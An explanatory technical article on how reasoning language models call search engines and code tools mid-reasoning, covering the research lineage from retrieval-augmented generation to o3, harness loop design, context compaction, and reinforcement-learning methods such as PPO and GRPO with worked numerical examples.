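# Tool use and web search inside the reasoning of language models, and whether it makes them agents

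## Background: from answering in one pass to searching while reasoning

Tool use means letting a language model hand part of a task to outside software, such as a search engine, a calculator or a Python interpreter. The model writes a request in an agreed format, known as a tool call. Ordinary software around the model, known as the harness, runs the request and adds the result to the text the model reads. Since 2025, developers have trained models to make tool calls in the middle of their reasoning and to continue reasoning from the results. A tool loop is the cycle of reasoning, calling a tool and reading the result, repeated until the model answers.

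### Tokens, context and chains of thought

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text roughly the size of a short word or a syllable. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 such steps.

The context window is the largest number of tokens that the model can take in at one step. The model can use only the information in that window and in its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that then stay fixed. Tokens typed by the user, written by the model or copied from a web page all enter the same calculation and affect the probabilities of the tokens that follow. Tool use depends on this, because a search result affects the answer by being added to the context window.

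A chain of thought is text that a model writes for itself while working towards an answer. Each intermediate step becomes input for the next, so the model does not have to get from question to answer in a single step. Researchers first got models to write this text by prompting, which means placing instructions or worked examples in the context window.

A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, through reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. During training, the model attempts each problem many times, each attempt gets a score, and the tokens of high-scoring attempts become more probable. If a problem has a known answer, a program can score each attempt by comparing the model's final answer with the known answer, so nobody has to judge the steps in between.

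### What a model lacks without tools

A model with no tools answers from its parameters alone (closed-book), and these stop changing when training ends. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) points out that such a model cannot easily expand or revise what it has stored. It also cannot look up the current date. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a set of questions that depend on today's date, such as which weekday it was 30 days ago. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, answered 0.8% of them correctly, while a model with 6.7 billion parameters and access to a calendar answered 27.3% correctly. More parameters could not have closed that gap, because the date was in neither the question nor the training data.

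Arithmetic is another weakness. In the same experiments, GPT-3 scored between 10.0% and 19.8% on three sets of word problems, while the much smaller model with a calculator scored between 29.4% and 44.0%. Long chains of thought have since greatly improved results. *Search-o1* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model from late 2024, solved 83.2% of a standard set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems without tools. Still, a model produces digits as it produces words, by sampling likely tokens, while a Python interpreter computes them, and this difference matters more as the numbers get longer.

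A model that has written down a false fact can check it only against its own parameters, which produced the error. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) sampled 50 correct and 50 incorrect attempts, made by chain of thought alone, at questions that require facts from two or more Wikipedia articles, and labelled them by hand. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures and also appeared in 14% of the attempts that reached the right answer.

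In a long chain the damage spreads. Li and colleagues give the case of a chemistry question about the number of carbon atoms left after a three-step reaction: a model unsure of the structure of trans-cinnamaldehyde has to assume one, and every later step inherits the assumption. They counted hedging words in QwQ's reasoning on graduate-level science questions and found "perhaps" more than 30 times per attempt on average. (A hedge is not proof of a missing fact, of course. Some of those will be ordinary weighing of alternatives.)

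### Five years of attempts to fix this

The 2020 remedy was to fetch documents first and answer second. Lewis and colleagues cut a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and trained a retriever to turn questions into vectors that lie close to those of useful passages. For a question $x$ the system fetches the top few passages $z$, and the probability of an answer $y$ is an average over them, weighted by how well each passage matched:

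$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

Retrieval-augmented generation, with a generator of only 400 million parameters, answered 44.5% of a set of real Google queries exactly, against 34.5% for a closed-book model with 11 billion. Swapping in a newer copy of Wikipedia updated the system's knowledge without retraining. However, the method is a fixed pipeline. It searches before the model starts writing, using the question itself as the query, and the model cannot choose to search again. It therefore cannot look up information if the need for it only becomes clear partway through the problem.

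OpenAI's *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) went further by giving GPT-3 a browser. The model used text commands to search, click links, find text in a page, scroll, quote passages, and stop to answer. It learned to do this by imitating about 6,000 demonstrations collected from people who used the same commands to answer questions from a Reddit forum. After every command, the model started with a fresh context containing a summary of the current state, so its reasoning did not run continuously from one page to the next. The best version generated 64 answers to each question and kept the one ranked highest by a second model trained on human preferences. Human judges preferred its answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time.

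The team also tried reinforcement learning. Judges preferred the resulting model's answers to those of the model trained only by imitation 58% of the time. Picking the best of 64 answers from the imitation-trained model did better, at 68%, and combining the two methods brought no significant benefit. The reward in 2021 was another model's estimate of what people would like, not a check against a known answer.

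ReAct, a year later, needed no training. Yao and colleagues prompted a frozen model, PaLM-540B, with a handful of human-written examples. Each example showed a thought, an action such as a Wikipedia search, and the text that came back, repeating these steps until it reached the answer. Formally, the model chooses from $A \cup L$, where $A$ is the set of actions that the environment responds to and $L$ is the set of all strings of language. An action from $A$ brings back an observation, while a thought from $L$ leaves the environment unchanged and only adds to the context that later choices depend on.

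ReAct scored higher than plain chain of thought on checking claims against Wikipedia (60.9% to 56.3%) but slightly lower on the multi-article questions (27.4% to 29.4%). None of the ReAct failures the team examined involved invented facts, but 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful, and 47% came from bad reasoning, including repeating the same thoughts and actions. The best scores came from combining ReAct with closed-book reasoning, using a simple rule to switch between them.

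A later critique, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024), reports that ReAct's gains on planning tasks such as AlfWorld, a text game set in a household, came from how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the task, not from interleaving thoughts with actions. Even swapping in synonyms hurt performance. This is a serious objection to ReAct as a planning method, but it applies less directly to the Wikipedia results, where the benefit was access to text that the model did not have.

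Toolformer trained tool use into the model's parameters instead of relying on the prompt. Schick and colleagues had a model insert candidate tool calls into ordinary web text, ran them all, and checked whether each made the words that followed easier to predict. Let $L^{+}$ be the prediction error when the model sees the call and its result, and $L^{-}$ the smaller of the errors with no call and with the call but no result. They kept a call only if $L^{-} - L^{+}$ reached a set threshold, then fine-tuned the model on the text with the remaining calls included. Because this text contained calls only where they helped prediction, the model learned *when* to call a tool as well as how.

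It did not call tools in a loop, though. The training data contained no examples of one call building on another, and the experiments allowed at most one call per input. If the first search found nothing useful, the model could not rephrase the query and try again.

The first reasoning models initially worked without tools, using only stored knowledge. OpenAI's o1, from autumn 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, gained their accuracy from longer chains of thought. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate line of work in the same years, which moved from prompting to supervised training on examples of tool use and then to reinforcement learning.

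Search-o1, published in January 2025, combined them by prompting. Li and colleagues instructed QwQ-32B-Preview that it could write a search query between two special markers at any point in its reasoning. When the closing marker appeared, the harness paused the model and ran the search. A separate pass of the same model condensed the pages to what was relevant to the current step, and the harness inserted that summary into the chain of thought. The scores on 198 graduate-level science questions were as follows:

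| Set-up, all with QwQ-32B-Preview | Correct |
|---|---|
| No retrieval | 58.1% |
| Fixed retrieval, once, before reasoning | 58.6% |
| Searches during reasoning, page text inserted directly | 61.6% |
| Searches during reasoning, pages condensed first | 63.6% |

Compared with no retrieval, fixed retrieval added one correct answer on the 198 science questions, and the full method added eleven. The sample is small, and on a set of programming problems the full method scored the same as the model without retrieval. Qwen2.5-32B, a model of the same size without the reasoning training, did no better on the science questions when it chose its own searches (47.0%) than with fixed retrieval (47.5%). Letting a model choose when to search seems to help only if the model can reason well enough to identify what information it lacks.

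### The release of o3 and o4-mini

OpenAI applied reinforcement learning to browsing again in deep research, a ChatGPT feature launched on 2 February 2025 that spends 5 to 30 minutes reading the web and then writes a report. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), it ran on a version of the then unreleased o3, trained by end-to-end reinforcement learning on hard browsing tasks to plan a search, backtrack and react to what it found. OpenAI's *Deep research system card* (2025) lists tasks with known answers that a program can grade among the training data. WebGPT's training had lacked such tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of over 3,000 expert-level questions, OpenAI reported 26.6% for deep research, against 9.1% for o1 and 9.4% for DeepSeek-R1. The systems differed in model, training and tools, so these scores do not show how much searching alone contributed.

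The general release came on 16 April 2025 with o3 and the smaller o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) wrote in its launch post that reinforcement learning had taught the models "not just how to use tools, but to reason about when to use them". In the accompanying system card, OpenAI (2025) described the models as using tools "in their chains of thought", for instance to crop an image, search the web or run Python on data partway through thinking.

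The launch post illustrates this with a question about how California's summer energy use will compare with last year's. The model can search for utility data, write Python code to build a forecast, draw a graph and explain the main factors. If a search finds little, it can try another. OpenAI also reported that o4-mini, given a Python interpreter, scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. It warned readers not to compare that score with those of models without tools, because a computer makes the exam easier.

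The April release combined existing techniques in general-purpose models, which could use all of ChatGPT's tools together and typically answered in under a minute. Toolformer had learned when to call tools in 2023, Search-o1 had put searches inside a long chain of thought three months before the release, and deep research had already combined browsing with reinforcement learning. The launch post does not describe the rewards or compare the models with versions trained to use tools in some other way, so readers have only the company's statement that training taught the models *when* to call tools. Open academic work such as Search-R1 shows more clearly how such training can work.

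Stored knowledge still mattered after models gained tools. On PersonQA, a test of facts about well-known people, o4-mini did worse than o1 and o3. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new o3 and o4-mini models reason with images and tools* quotes OpenAI's explanation that smaller models have less world knowledge and hallucinate more.

By 2026 the design had become a standard part of the research literature. Hu and colleagues treat reward-trained tool use as the field's current stage. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in a survey revised that September, list tool use and search with planning among the foundations of what they call agentic reasoning. Surveys are only indirect evidence about commercial products, but OpenAI was still extending deep research in February 2026, when it opened the feature to outside apps, though it has since withdrawn o3 and o4-mini from ChatGPT.

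The vocabulary of agents spread along with the design. OpenAI wrote in its launch post that its models use tools "agentically", and Liu and colleagues contrast language models as "passive sequence predictors" with autonomous agents that plan and act. This raises two questions. The first is which problems a model can solve only with the loop, and how much of the measured gain comes from searching. The second is whether a model running in such a loop is an agent, or whether "agentic" is just a name for a program that calls other programs.

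## How a tool call works inside a chain of thought

A tool call is only text, so the harness has to detect it and run the tool. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) sets out the whole loop in 23 lines of pseudocode for a model with one tool, a search engine. Commercial systems add features to this loop but keep its basic structure.

### The loop, step by step

The prompt tells the model how to lay out its text. Reasoning, search queries and the final answer each go between their own pair of markers, short fixed tags that open and close a passage. The harness puts search results between information markers. It then runs the following program, in which B is the largest number of actions it allows:

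```
count = 0
while count < B:
    let the model generate until it writes a closing search marker,
        a closing answer marker or the end-of-text token
    add what it wrote to the context
    if it wrote a complete search request:
        run the search
        add the results to the context between information markers
    else if it wrote a complete answer:
        stop and return the trajectory
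    else:
        add "My action is not correct. Let me rethink."
    count = count + 1
return the trajectory, with or without an answer
```

Because the model produces one token at a time, the harness can check each token as it arrives. When the closing search marker appears, the harness stops generation, extracts the query, sends it to the search engine and adds the results to the text. Then it runs the model again on the longer text.

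Generation has to stop after a tool call because the model can also write a plausible result itself. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model only on trajectories that used a Python interpreter, then tested it without one. The model kept writing programs, made up their outputs and reasoned from those until it ran out of tokens.

The last branch of the program handles malformed calls. If the model stops without a complete query or answer, the harness inserts the sentence about rethinking and lets the model continue. The sentence is in the first person and becomes part of the chain of thought, although the model did not write it. A malformed call also uses up one of the B actions.

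The prompt describes searches as unlimited and does not mention B. A search on the last permitted action is wasted because the harness adds the results and then ends the loop before the model can use them.

### A worked example

The example question is "Which river flows through the city where the discoverer of Uranus was born?", with B set to 4. A large model could probably answer it from memory. The trace below is invented, but it follows the program exactly and includes one malformed step.

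| Action | Who wrote the text | Text added to the context |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | Developer and user | The instructions, followed by the question |
| 1 | Model | Reasoning that it needs the discoverer's birthplace first, then a search request: "discoverer of Uranus birthplace" |
| 1 | Web page, between markers from the harness | "William Herschel, who discovered Uranus in 1781, was born in Hanover." |
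| 2 | Model | Reasoning that the city is Hanover and that its river comes next, then the end of its text, with no request |
| 2 | Harness | "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." |
| 3 | Model | Reasoning that it should look the river up, then a search request: "river through Hanover" |
| 3 | Web page, between markers from the harness | "Hanover lies on the River Leine." |
| 4 | Model | Reasoning that both facts are now in place, then the answer: the Leine |

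The second query contains the word "Hanover", which the model took from the first result. The malformed step counted toward B, so if B had been 3, the loop would have ended just after the harness pasted in the sentence about the Leine, before the model could answer.

### Question, history and sandbox

A search leaves the documents it reads unchanged, but code can create variables and files that later code depends on. Cheng and colleagues therefore describe the state of the loop at turn $\tau$ with three parts:

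$$s_\tau = (x, H_\tau, E_\tau)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $H_\tau$ is the history of everything written and returned so far, and $E_\tau$ is the state of the sandbox, the closed-off environment in which the code runs. The model takes an action $a_\tau$, which is either reasoning or code. Code brings back an observation $o_\tau$, for example an error message or whatever the program printed. The question stays the same, running the code puts the sandbox into a new state $E_{\tau+1}$, and the history grows:

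$$H_{\tau+1} = H_\tau \oplus a_\tau \oplus o_\tau$$

where $\oplus$ means adding text to the end. Reasoning returns no observation and leaves the sandbox as it was. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or reaches the turn budget.

The model computes its next token from $x$ and $H_\tau$ alone, so the contents of the sandbox affect that token only through what a program prints. Suppose the model's code stores 10,000 prime numbers in a variable and prints how many there are. The count is added to the history, and later code can use the list itself without the list ever entering the history.

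Models differ in how much they build on earlier code. In the same sandbox, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote snippets that averaged 137 tokens and reused earlier variables, while MiniMax-M2.7 wrote self-contained programs that averaged 325 tokens and often repeated definitions.

The developer decides what carries over between calls. In *RECAP*, Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026) gave a model a command line for repairing software. Edited files persist from one call to the next, but each call opens a new shell, so changes to the working directory and environment variables are lost.

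### Searching, fetching and summarising

Most search tools return short extracts, and the model needs a separate fetch tool to read further. Jiang and colleagues also used BrowseComp-Plus, a test of hard-to-find facts in a fixed collection of web documents. Their search tool returns the five best matches, each with an identifier and its first 512 tokens. Their fetch tool takes an identifier and returns the first 4,096 tokens of that document, so the model cannot read the rest of a longer document. The model submits its answer with a third tool, so stopping is also a tool call in this set-up.

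A fetched page can be long and mostly irrelevant, so some systems have a second model read it. *UNIBROWSE* (Wei, Zong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for both text and images. Its page tool takes a web address and a query. An auxiliary model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reads the page and returns a summary that addresses the query, so the raw page never enters the main model's context. Search-o1 had used a second pass of the main model to do this.

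Summarizing the page saves space, but the main model has to write its question before it receives any of the page's text, and it cannot check the summary against the original. If the auxiliary model leaves out a footnote that changes a figure's meaning, the main model gets no indication that the footnote exists.

### Who runs the tool

In Search-R1, the researchers run the model and the search engine together. Most developers instead reach a model through an API, which lets them send requests to the company that hosts it. They describe each tool's name, purpose and arguments. When the model writes a call, the company's server sends the developer's program the tool's name and the arguments for that call. The program runs the tool and sends the result back in a new request.

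*Thinking Mode*, a page in DeepSeek's developer documentation, records an example in which a user asks for tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou. The model first calls a tool for today's date, which returns 19 April 2026. It works out that tomorrow is the 20th, then calls a weather tool with the city and that date. When the user then asks about Guangzhou, the model reuses the date from the history and calls only the weather tool.

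The weather tool in this example is a dummy that returns "Cloudy 7~13°C" for any city on any date. The model's reasoning includes the observation that Guangzhou's result is the same as Hangzhou's, but the model does not follow this up. It presents the result as a forecast and suggests a light jacket. Output from a dummy tool looks the same to the model as output from a weather service, so it can only judge whether the text is plausible.

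The sample program in OpenAI's May 2025 guide, *Managing Function Calls With Reasoning Models*, runs tools and returns their results until the model responds without a tool call. For one question about Olympic host cities, o4-mini makes nine database lookups and nine web searches, one after another. If the model requests a tool that does not exist, the program returns an error message as the result, much as Search-R1's harness inserts its sentence about rethinking. Neither OpenAI's sample loop nor DeepSeek's limits the number of calls, so a developer who copies one has to add a limit. Jiang and colleagues allow 100 steps for searching and 200 for repairing software.

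With provider-run tools, the company's servers carry out the search within a single request, and the developer receives the finished text. This saves the developer work, but a developer who runs the tool can log, limit or block each call before it happens. The same OpenAI guide combines both arrangements. At the time, reasoning models could not use OpenAI's built-in web search through the API, so the guide's search tool passed each query to GPT-4o mini, which could, and told it to reply with only the result. The reasoning model, o4-mini, therefore read GPT-4o mini's account of the web.

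### Keeping the reasoning between calls

Every new request has to include the history so far. If a developer leaves the model's earlier reasoning out of that history, the model may lose access to its reasons for making earlier calls. Whether it reasons again after each result is a separate design choice.

Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* illustrates reasoning after each result with a question about revenue. The model has to multiply 150 units by $50 and compare the total with the monthly average in a database. Without reasoning between calls, it thinks once at the start, calls the calculator, calls the database and answers. With reasoning between calls, it comments on the $7,500 total before querying the database, then works out that this is 44% above the $5,200 average before it answers. Both versions can chain calls, but only the second gives the model room to reconsider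 after an unexpected result. According to Anthropic, its Claude Sonnet 5.5 can reason between calls without any special setting.

Several companies now require developers to send a model's earlier reasoning back with later requests. DeepSeek ignores reasoning from turns in which the model used no tools, but once the model has called a tool, the developer's program must include the reasoning in every later request or the server returns an error. Xiaomi MiMo's *Passing Back reasoning_content in Multi-Turn Conversations for Agent Products* sets a similar rule and explains that missing reasoning leaves the model with an incomplete context. OpenAI's 2025 guide also warns of an error if reasoning is missing. Anthropic attaches a signature to each block of reasoning and asks developers to return it unmodified because the blocks "carry the reasoning behind Claude's tool calls", according to its *Steering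 thinking*.

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report on models from the Chinese company MiniMax, writes the two options as formulas. With $r_t$ for the reasoning at step $t$, $a_t$ for the call and $o_t$ for the result, the history grows in one of two ways:

$$H_{t+1} = H_t \oplus r_t \oplus a_t \oplus o_t \qquad \text{(reasoning kept)}$$

$$H_{t+1} = H_t \oplus a_t \oplus o_t \qquad \text{(reasoning dropped)}$$

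Without $r_t$, the model's context contains the queries and results but not the conclusions the model drew from them. This would do little harm in the Uranus example, because the answer is almost explicit in the results. But in a search for an obscure person with twelve candidates, the reasoning may be the only record of which candidates the model has ruled out and why. Without it, the model has to work this out again at every step and may reach a different conclusion each time.

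MiniMax (2025) measured the effect on its own M2 model:

| Test | Reasoning kept | Reasoning dropped |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (facts that are hard to find on the web) | 44.0 | 31.4 |
| Tau² (customer-service tasks with tools) | 87 | 64 |
| GAIA (questions for a general assistant) | 75.7 | 67.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 69.4 | 67.2 |

MiniMax produced these figures itself and published them to persuade developers to send the reasoning back. It also designed M2 to work with its earlier reasoning in view, so some of the loss may come from giving the model a history unlike the kind it was designed for. The small difference on software repair could mean that edited files and test output contain much of the same information as the reasoning, although MiniMax did not test this.

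*DeepTool* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning improved the scores of a small model with a Python tool on all seven mathematics and science tests. On the 2025 AIME, the score rose from 25.8% to 30.0%. With 30 problems and eight attempts at each, that is ten more correct attempts out of 240. The gains are consistent with MiniMax's results, but the evidence for a gain on the AIME is weak.

A model that keeps its reasoning also keeps the mistakes in it. In another example from OpenAI's guide, the user asks about cities that hosted the Summer Olympics in the last 20 years. The summary of o4-mini's reasoning leaves out Paris "since it hasn't hosted yet", although the 2024 Games were already over. The model used web search to look up the climates of London and Tokyo, but it never checked the claim about Paris, and its answer omitted the city.

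### When the context fills up

Everything the loop adds stays in the context window. The tool sizes from Jiang and colleagues show how quickly it fills. One search returns up to 5 × 512 = 2,560 tokens and one fetch up to 4,096. Suppose the model writes 400 tokens of reasoning and request before each call, and the prompt takes 1,000 tokens. A search followed by a fetch then adds

$$2{,}560 + 4{,}096 + 2 \times 400 = 7{,}456 \text{ tokens.}$$

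A window of 32,000 tokens has room for four such pairs, and one of 128,000 for seventeen. The 100 steps that Jiang and colleagues allow would need about 374,000 tokens. *Top Agentic Results, Open Weights* reports that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, makes hundreds of calls in a row and reasons between them. At the sizes assumed here, 300 calls would add over 1.1 million tokens.

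With page summaries, the context window takes longer to fill. If each fetch returned 300 tokens instead of 4,096, a pair would take 3,660 tokens, and the larger window would hold 34 pairs instead of 17.

Long histories also take more computation to process, because every request includes the whole history again. Over the seventeen pairs that fit in 128,000 tokens, the model writes 13,600 tokens, but the inputs to its 34 requests total about 2.1 million. Providers reduce this computation by caching, which means storing their calculations for the part of the text that has not changed. Cached text still takes up the same amount of room in the window.

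### Compaction

The usual remedy is compaction, in which the harness replaces most of the history with a summary. Jiang and colleagues trigger it when the context reaches a set length. The harness pauses the task and asks the model for a handover note that covers progress so far, key decisions, constraints, remaining steps and any data needed to continue. If $I$ is the original task and $m$ is the summary, the new context is

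$$\tilde{h} = (I,\; m,\; \text{the last } k \text{ calls and results})$$

In their experiments $k$ is 1, and the harness allows up to three compactions per attempt. According to the prompt, "another agent" began the work and wrote the summary. Compaction doesn't change the sandbox, so edited files remain even if the summary does not mention them. But the model loses the exact wording of earlier pages unless it searches for it again. A second compaction summarises a context that already begins with a summary, so details missing from the first summary are also missing from the second.

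Without special training, compaction hurts performance. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, answered 49.2% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly with a 128,000-token window and 40.7% with a 32,000-token window and compaction. Reinforcement learning can help, but a reward based only on the final result gives little information about any one summary, because the model can make a careless mistake twenty steps after a good summary or guess correctly after a poor one.

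RECAP adds a more direct signal, based on the principle that a good summary should leave the model's later behaviour unchanged. After a compaction, the model continues from the summary. For each token it writes, the training program also calculates how probable the model would have found that token with the full history $h$ still in view. The distortion caused by a summary is the total difference between the two sets of probabilities:

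$$D(m) = \sum_{j} \mathrm{KL}\big(\, p(\cdot \mid \tilde{h}, s_j)\;\|\;p(\cdot \mid h, s_j) \,\big)$$

The sum runs over the tokens the model writes before the next compaction or the end of the task, and $s_j$ is the text between the last compaction and token $j$. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical.

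Training uses this comparison to reward the tokens of a summary for low distortion and to adjust each later token according to $\log \big( p(\text{token} \mid h, s_j) / p(\text{token} \mid \tilde{h}, s_j) \big)$. Suppose the full history shows that a candidate is wrong, but the summary leaves this out, and the model begins another search for that candidate. If the first token of the candidate's name has a probability of 0.2 given the summary and 0.05 given the full history, the adjustment is $\log 0.25 \approx -1.4$, and training makes the token less likely. The method adds both signals, with a weight $\lambda$, to the ordinary reward for completing the task. It needs no extra attempts because it rescores text that the model has already written.

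| Qwen3.5-4B | Window | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training, no compaction | 128K | 49.2% | 49.8% |
| Trained on task reward, no compaction | 128K | 63.8% | 55.5% |
| No further training, with compaction | 32K | 40.7% | 45.8% |
| Trained on task reward, with compaction | 32K | 58.2% | 46.8% |
| Trained with RECAP, with compaction | 32K | 62.8% | 51.1% |

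On BrowseComp-Plus, RECAP nearly matches the model trained with a window four times as large. It beats training on task reward alone by 4.6 points, but that is about seven of the 150 test questions, and RECAP's score had a standard deviation of 3.9 points across four runs. Its 4.3-point lead on software repair is more reliable because the test has 500 tasks and the scores varied less. RECAP still scores 4.4 points below the large-window model there, so compaction still lowers performance somewhat.

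Jiang and colleagues also tested the two signals separately. On BrowseComp-Plus, rewarding better summaries lowered the score slightly, from 58.2% to 56.7%, and made the summaries over 50% longer. Adjusting the later tokens alone raised the score to 60.3%, with summaries less than half as long. Much of the benefit on this test seems to come from teaching the model to work from a summary rather than to write a better one. On software repair, neither signal did much alone, and the 4.3-point gain appeared only when both were used.

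The software result also depends on the weight $\lambda$. Of the four values tested, two scored 46.3% and 46.5%, slightly below training on task reward alone. The researchers properly chose their value on separate validation tasks, but a gain that disappears at nearby settings may be hard to reproduce elsewhere. All the experiments used one 4-billion-parameter model with its thinking mode switched off, so it wrote only a short explanation before each call. The method has not been tested on a reasoning model, whose history includes long chains of thought.

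## How reinforcement learning teaches a model to search

Before 2025, most training in tool use relied on imitation, in which developers collected examples of good tool calls and trained a model to reproduce them. For search, each example has to contain a full sequence of queries, results and decisions, which is expensive to collect. Reinforcement learning requires only questions with known answers, because the model produces its own examples by trying to answer the questions with a search engine.

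### The search engine as part of the environment

Language models learn by gradient descent. Software calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the score, then shifts all the parameters in the direction that improves it. The calculation works backwards from the score through every operation that led to it, and each operation has to respond smoothly to small changes in its input. But changing one word in a search query can leave the list of returned passages as it was or replace it entirely, so no gradient passes through the search engine.

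Reinforcement learning gets around this by treating the search engine as part of the environment, which means everything outside the model that responds to its actions. Let $x$ be the question and $y$ the trajectory, the whole record of one attempt, including the passages that came back. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t\,:\,\text{model wrote } y_t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;+\; \sum_{k} \log p(d_k \mid q_k)$$

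Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, the model with parameters $\theta$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything in the trajectory before token $t$. The engine returns passages $d_k$ for the query $q_k$. Only the first sum contains $\theta$, so the second disappears when we take the derivative with respect to $\theta$. Training therefore doesn't require knowing how the engine ranks its pages.

What remains is the policy gradient. In the form that Cheng and colleagues give, it is

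$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\, A_t\Big]$$

$J$ is the average reward, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over questions and attempts. $A_t$ is the advantage, which measures how much better the attempt did than expected. The update makes token $t$ more likely in that context if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The reward arrives only after the final answer, so the model has to finish an attempt before any of its tokens can be assigned an advantage.

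### The objective and the loss mask

Jin and colleagues train Search-R1 to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big]$$

As before, the average is over questions and attempts, and the model and the search engine $\mathcal{R}$ produce each attempt together. The reward $r(x,y)$ is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer exactly and 0 otherwise. The model gets no reward for searching, for a good query or for correct formatting. The second term penalizes the model for drifting from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a fixed reference model. It uses the same KL divergence as RECAP, and its weight $\beta$ is only 0.001.

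Most of the experiments use an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It compares the probability of each token under the current model with its probability when the model wrote it:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}; \mathcal{R})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}; \mathcal{R})}$$

It then maximises

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{PPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_t I(y_t)} \sum_t I(y_t)\, \min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\right]$$

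The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ at 0.2. If a word in a successful attempt had a probability of 0.10 when the model wrote it, the objective improves as that probability rises to 0.12 and then stops improving. This limits how much one lucky batch of attempts can change the model.

$I(y_t)$ is the loss mask, which is 1 for a token that the model wrote and 0 for a token from the search results. Without it, the software would treat retrieved text as the model's own output, making sentences from Wikipedia more probable after a success and less probable after a failure. The derivation above shows that the gradient should have no terms for retrieved tokens. These tokens still affect training because they remain in $y_{<t}$, and the model learns to choose its next words based on them.

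Compaction adds summaries to the context, and a training method must either mask them or train on them. *Glasseek* (2026), a training method for long searches, splits each attempt wherever the harness compacted the history. It trains the model on each piece using the context the model had at the time, and it masks the summaries along with the tool results. RECAP instead trains the model to write the summaries.

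PPO computes advantages using a second network, the critic, which estimates the eventual reward at each point in an attempt. With Search-R1's settings, and ignoring the drift penalty, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's estimate just before that token. Suppose the estimate is 0.3 before a query and 0.8 after the results arrive. If the attempt succeeds and earns a reward of 1, the query's tokens get an advantage of 0.7 and the next tokens get 0.2. In a successful attempt, tokens therefore get more credit when the critic's estimate before them was lower.

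Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek developed, has no critic. According to Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models*, this saves a great deal of memory. The model makes $G$ attempts at the same question, and the advantage of attempt $i$ depends on how its reward $r_i$ compares with the rest of the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

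Every token the model wrote in attempt $i$ gets this same advantage. The clipping and the mask work as in PPO.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, the model makes four attempts at the question about the river that flows through the birthplace of the discoverer of Uranus.

| Attempt | What the model does | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for the birthplace, then for the population of Hanover, then for its river, and answers "Leine" | 1 | +1.73 |
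| 2 | Assumes without searching that Herschel was born in Bath, and answers "Avon" | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | Searches for the birthplace, finds Hanover, and guesses "Weser" | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Rewords one query until it reaches the action limit | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2}{4}} \approx 0.43$$

The successful attempt therefore has an advantage of $0.75 / 0.43 \approx 1.73$, and each failure has $-0.25 / 0.43 \approx -0.58$.

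In the first attempt, the update reinforces every token the model wrote, including the query about Hanover's population, which contributed nothing to the answer. The mask excludes the passages about Herschel and the Leine from the update. In the third attempt, the birthplace query was right, but the update makes it less likely because the model later guessed the river. This is the problem of credit assignment, which arises because the reward shows which attempts succeeded but not which steps contributed to the result.

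Over thousands of groups, many of these errors cancel out. If asking about the population neither helps nor hurts, that query will appear about as often in failed attempts as in successful ones, and its positive and negative updates will roughly balance. The birthplace query will appear more often in successful attempts, so training will make the model more likely to use it.

The averaging does not remove wasteful habits that accompany success. In one trace from Search-R1, the model is asked where the singer behind the perfume Curious was born. It finds that the singer is Britney Spears and that she was born in McComb, Mississippi, then searches for McComb before answering. Jin and colleagues describe the extra search as self-verification. That may be right, but a reward based only on the final answer would reinforce the search just as strongly if it served no purpose, because a model that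 already has the answer usually succeeds.

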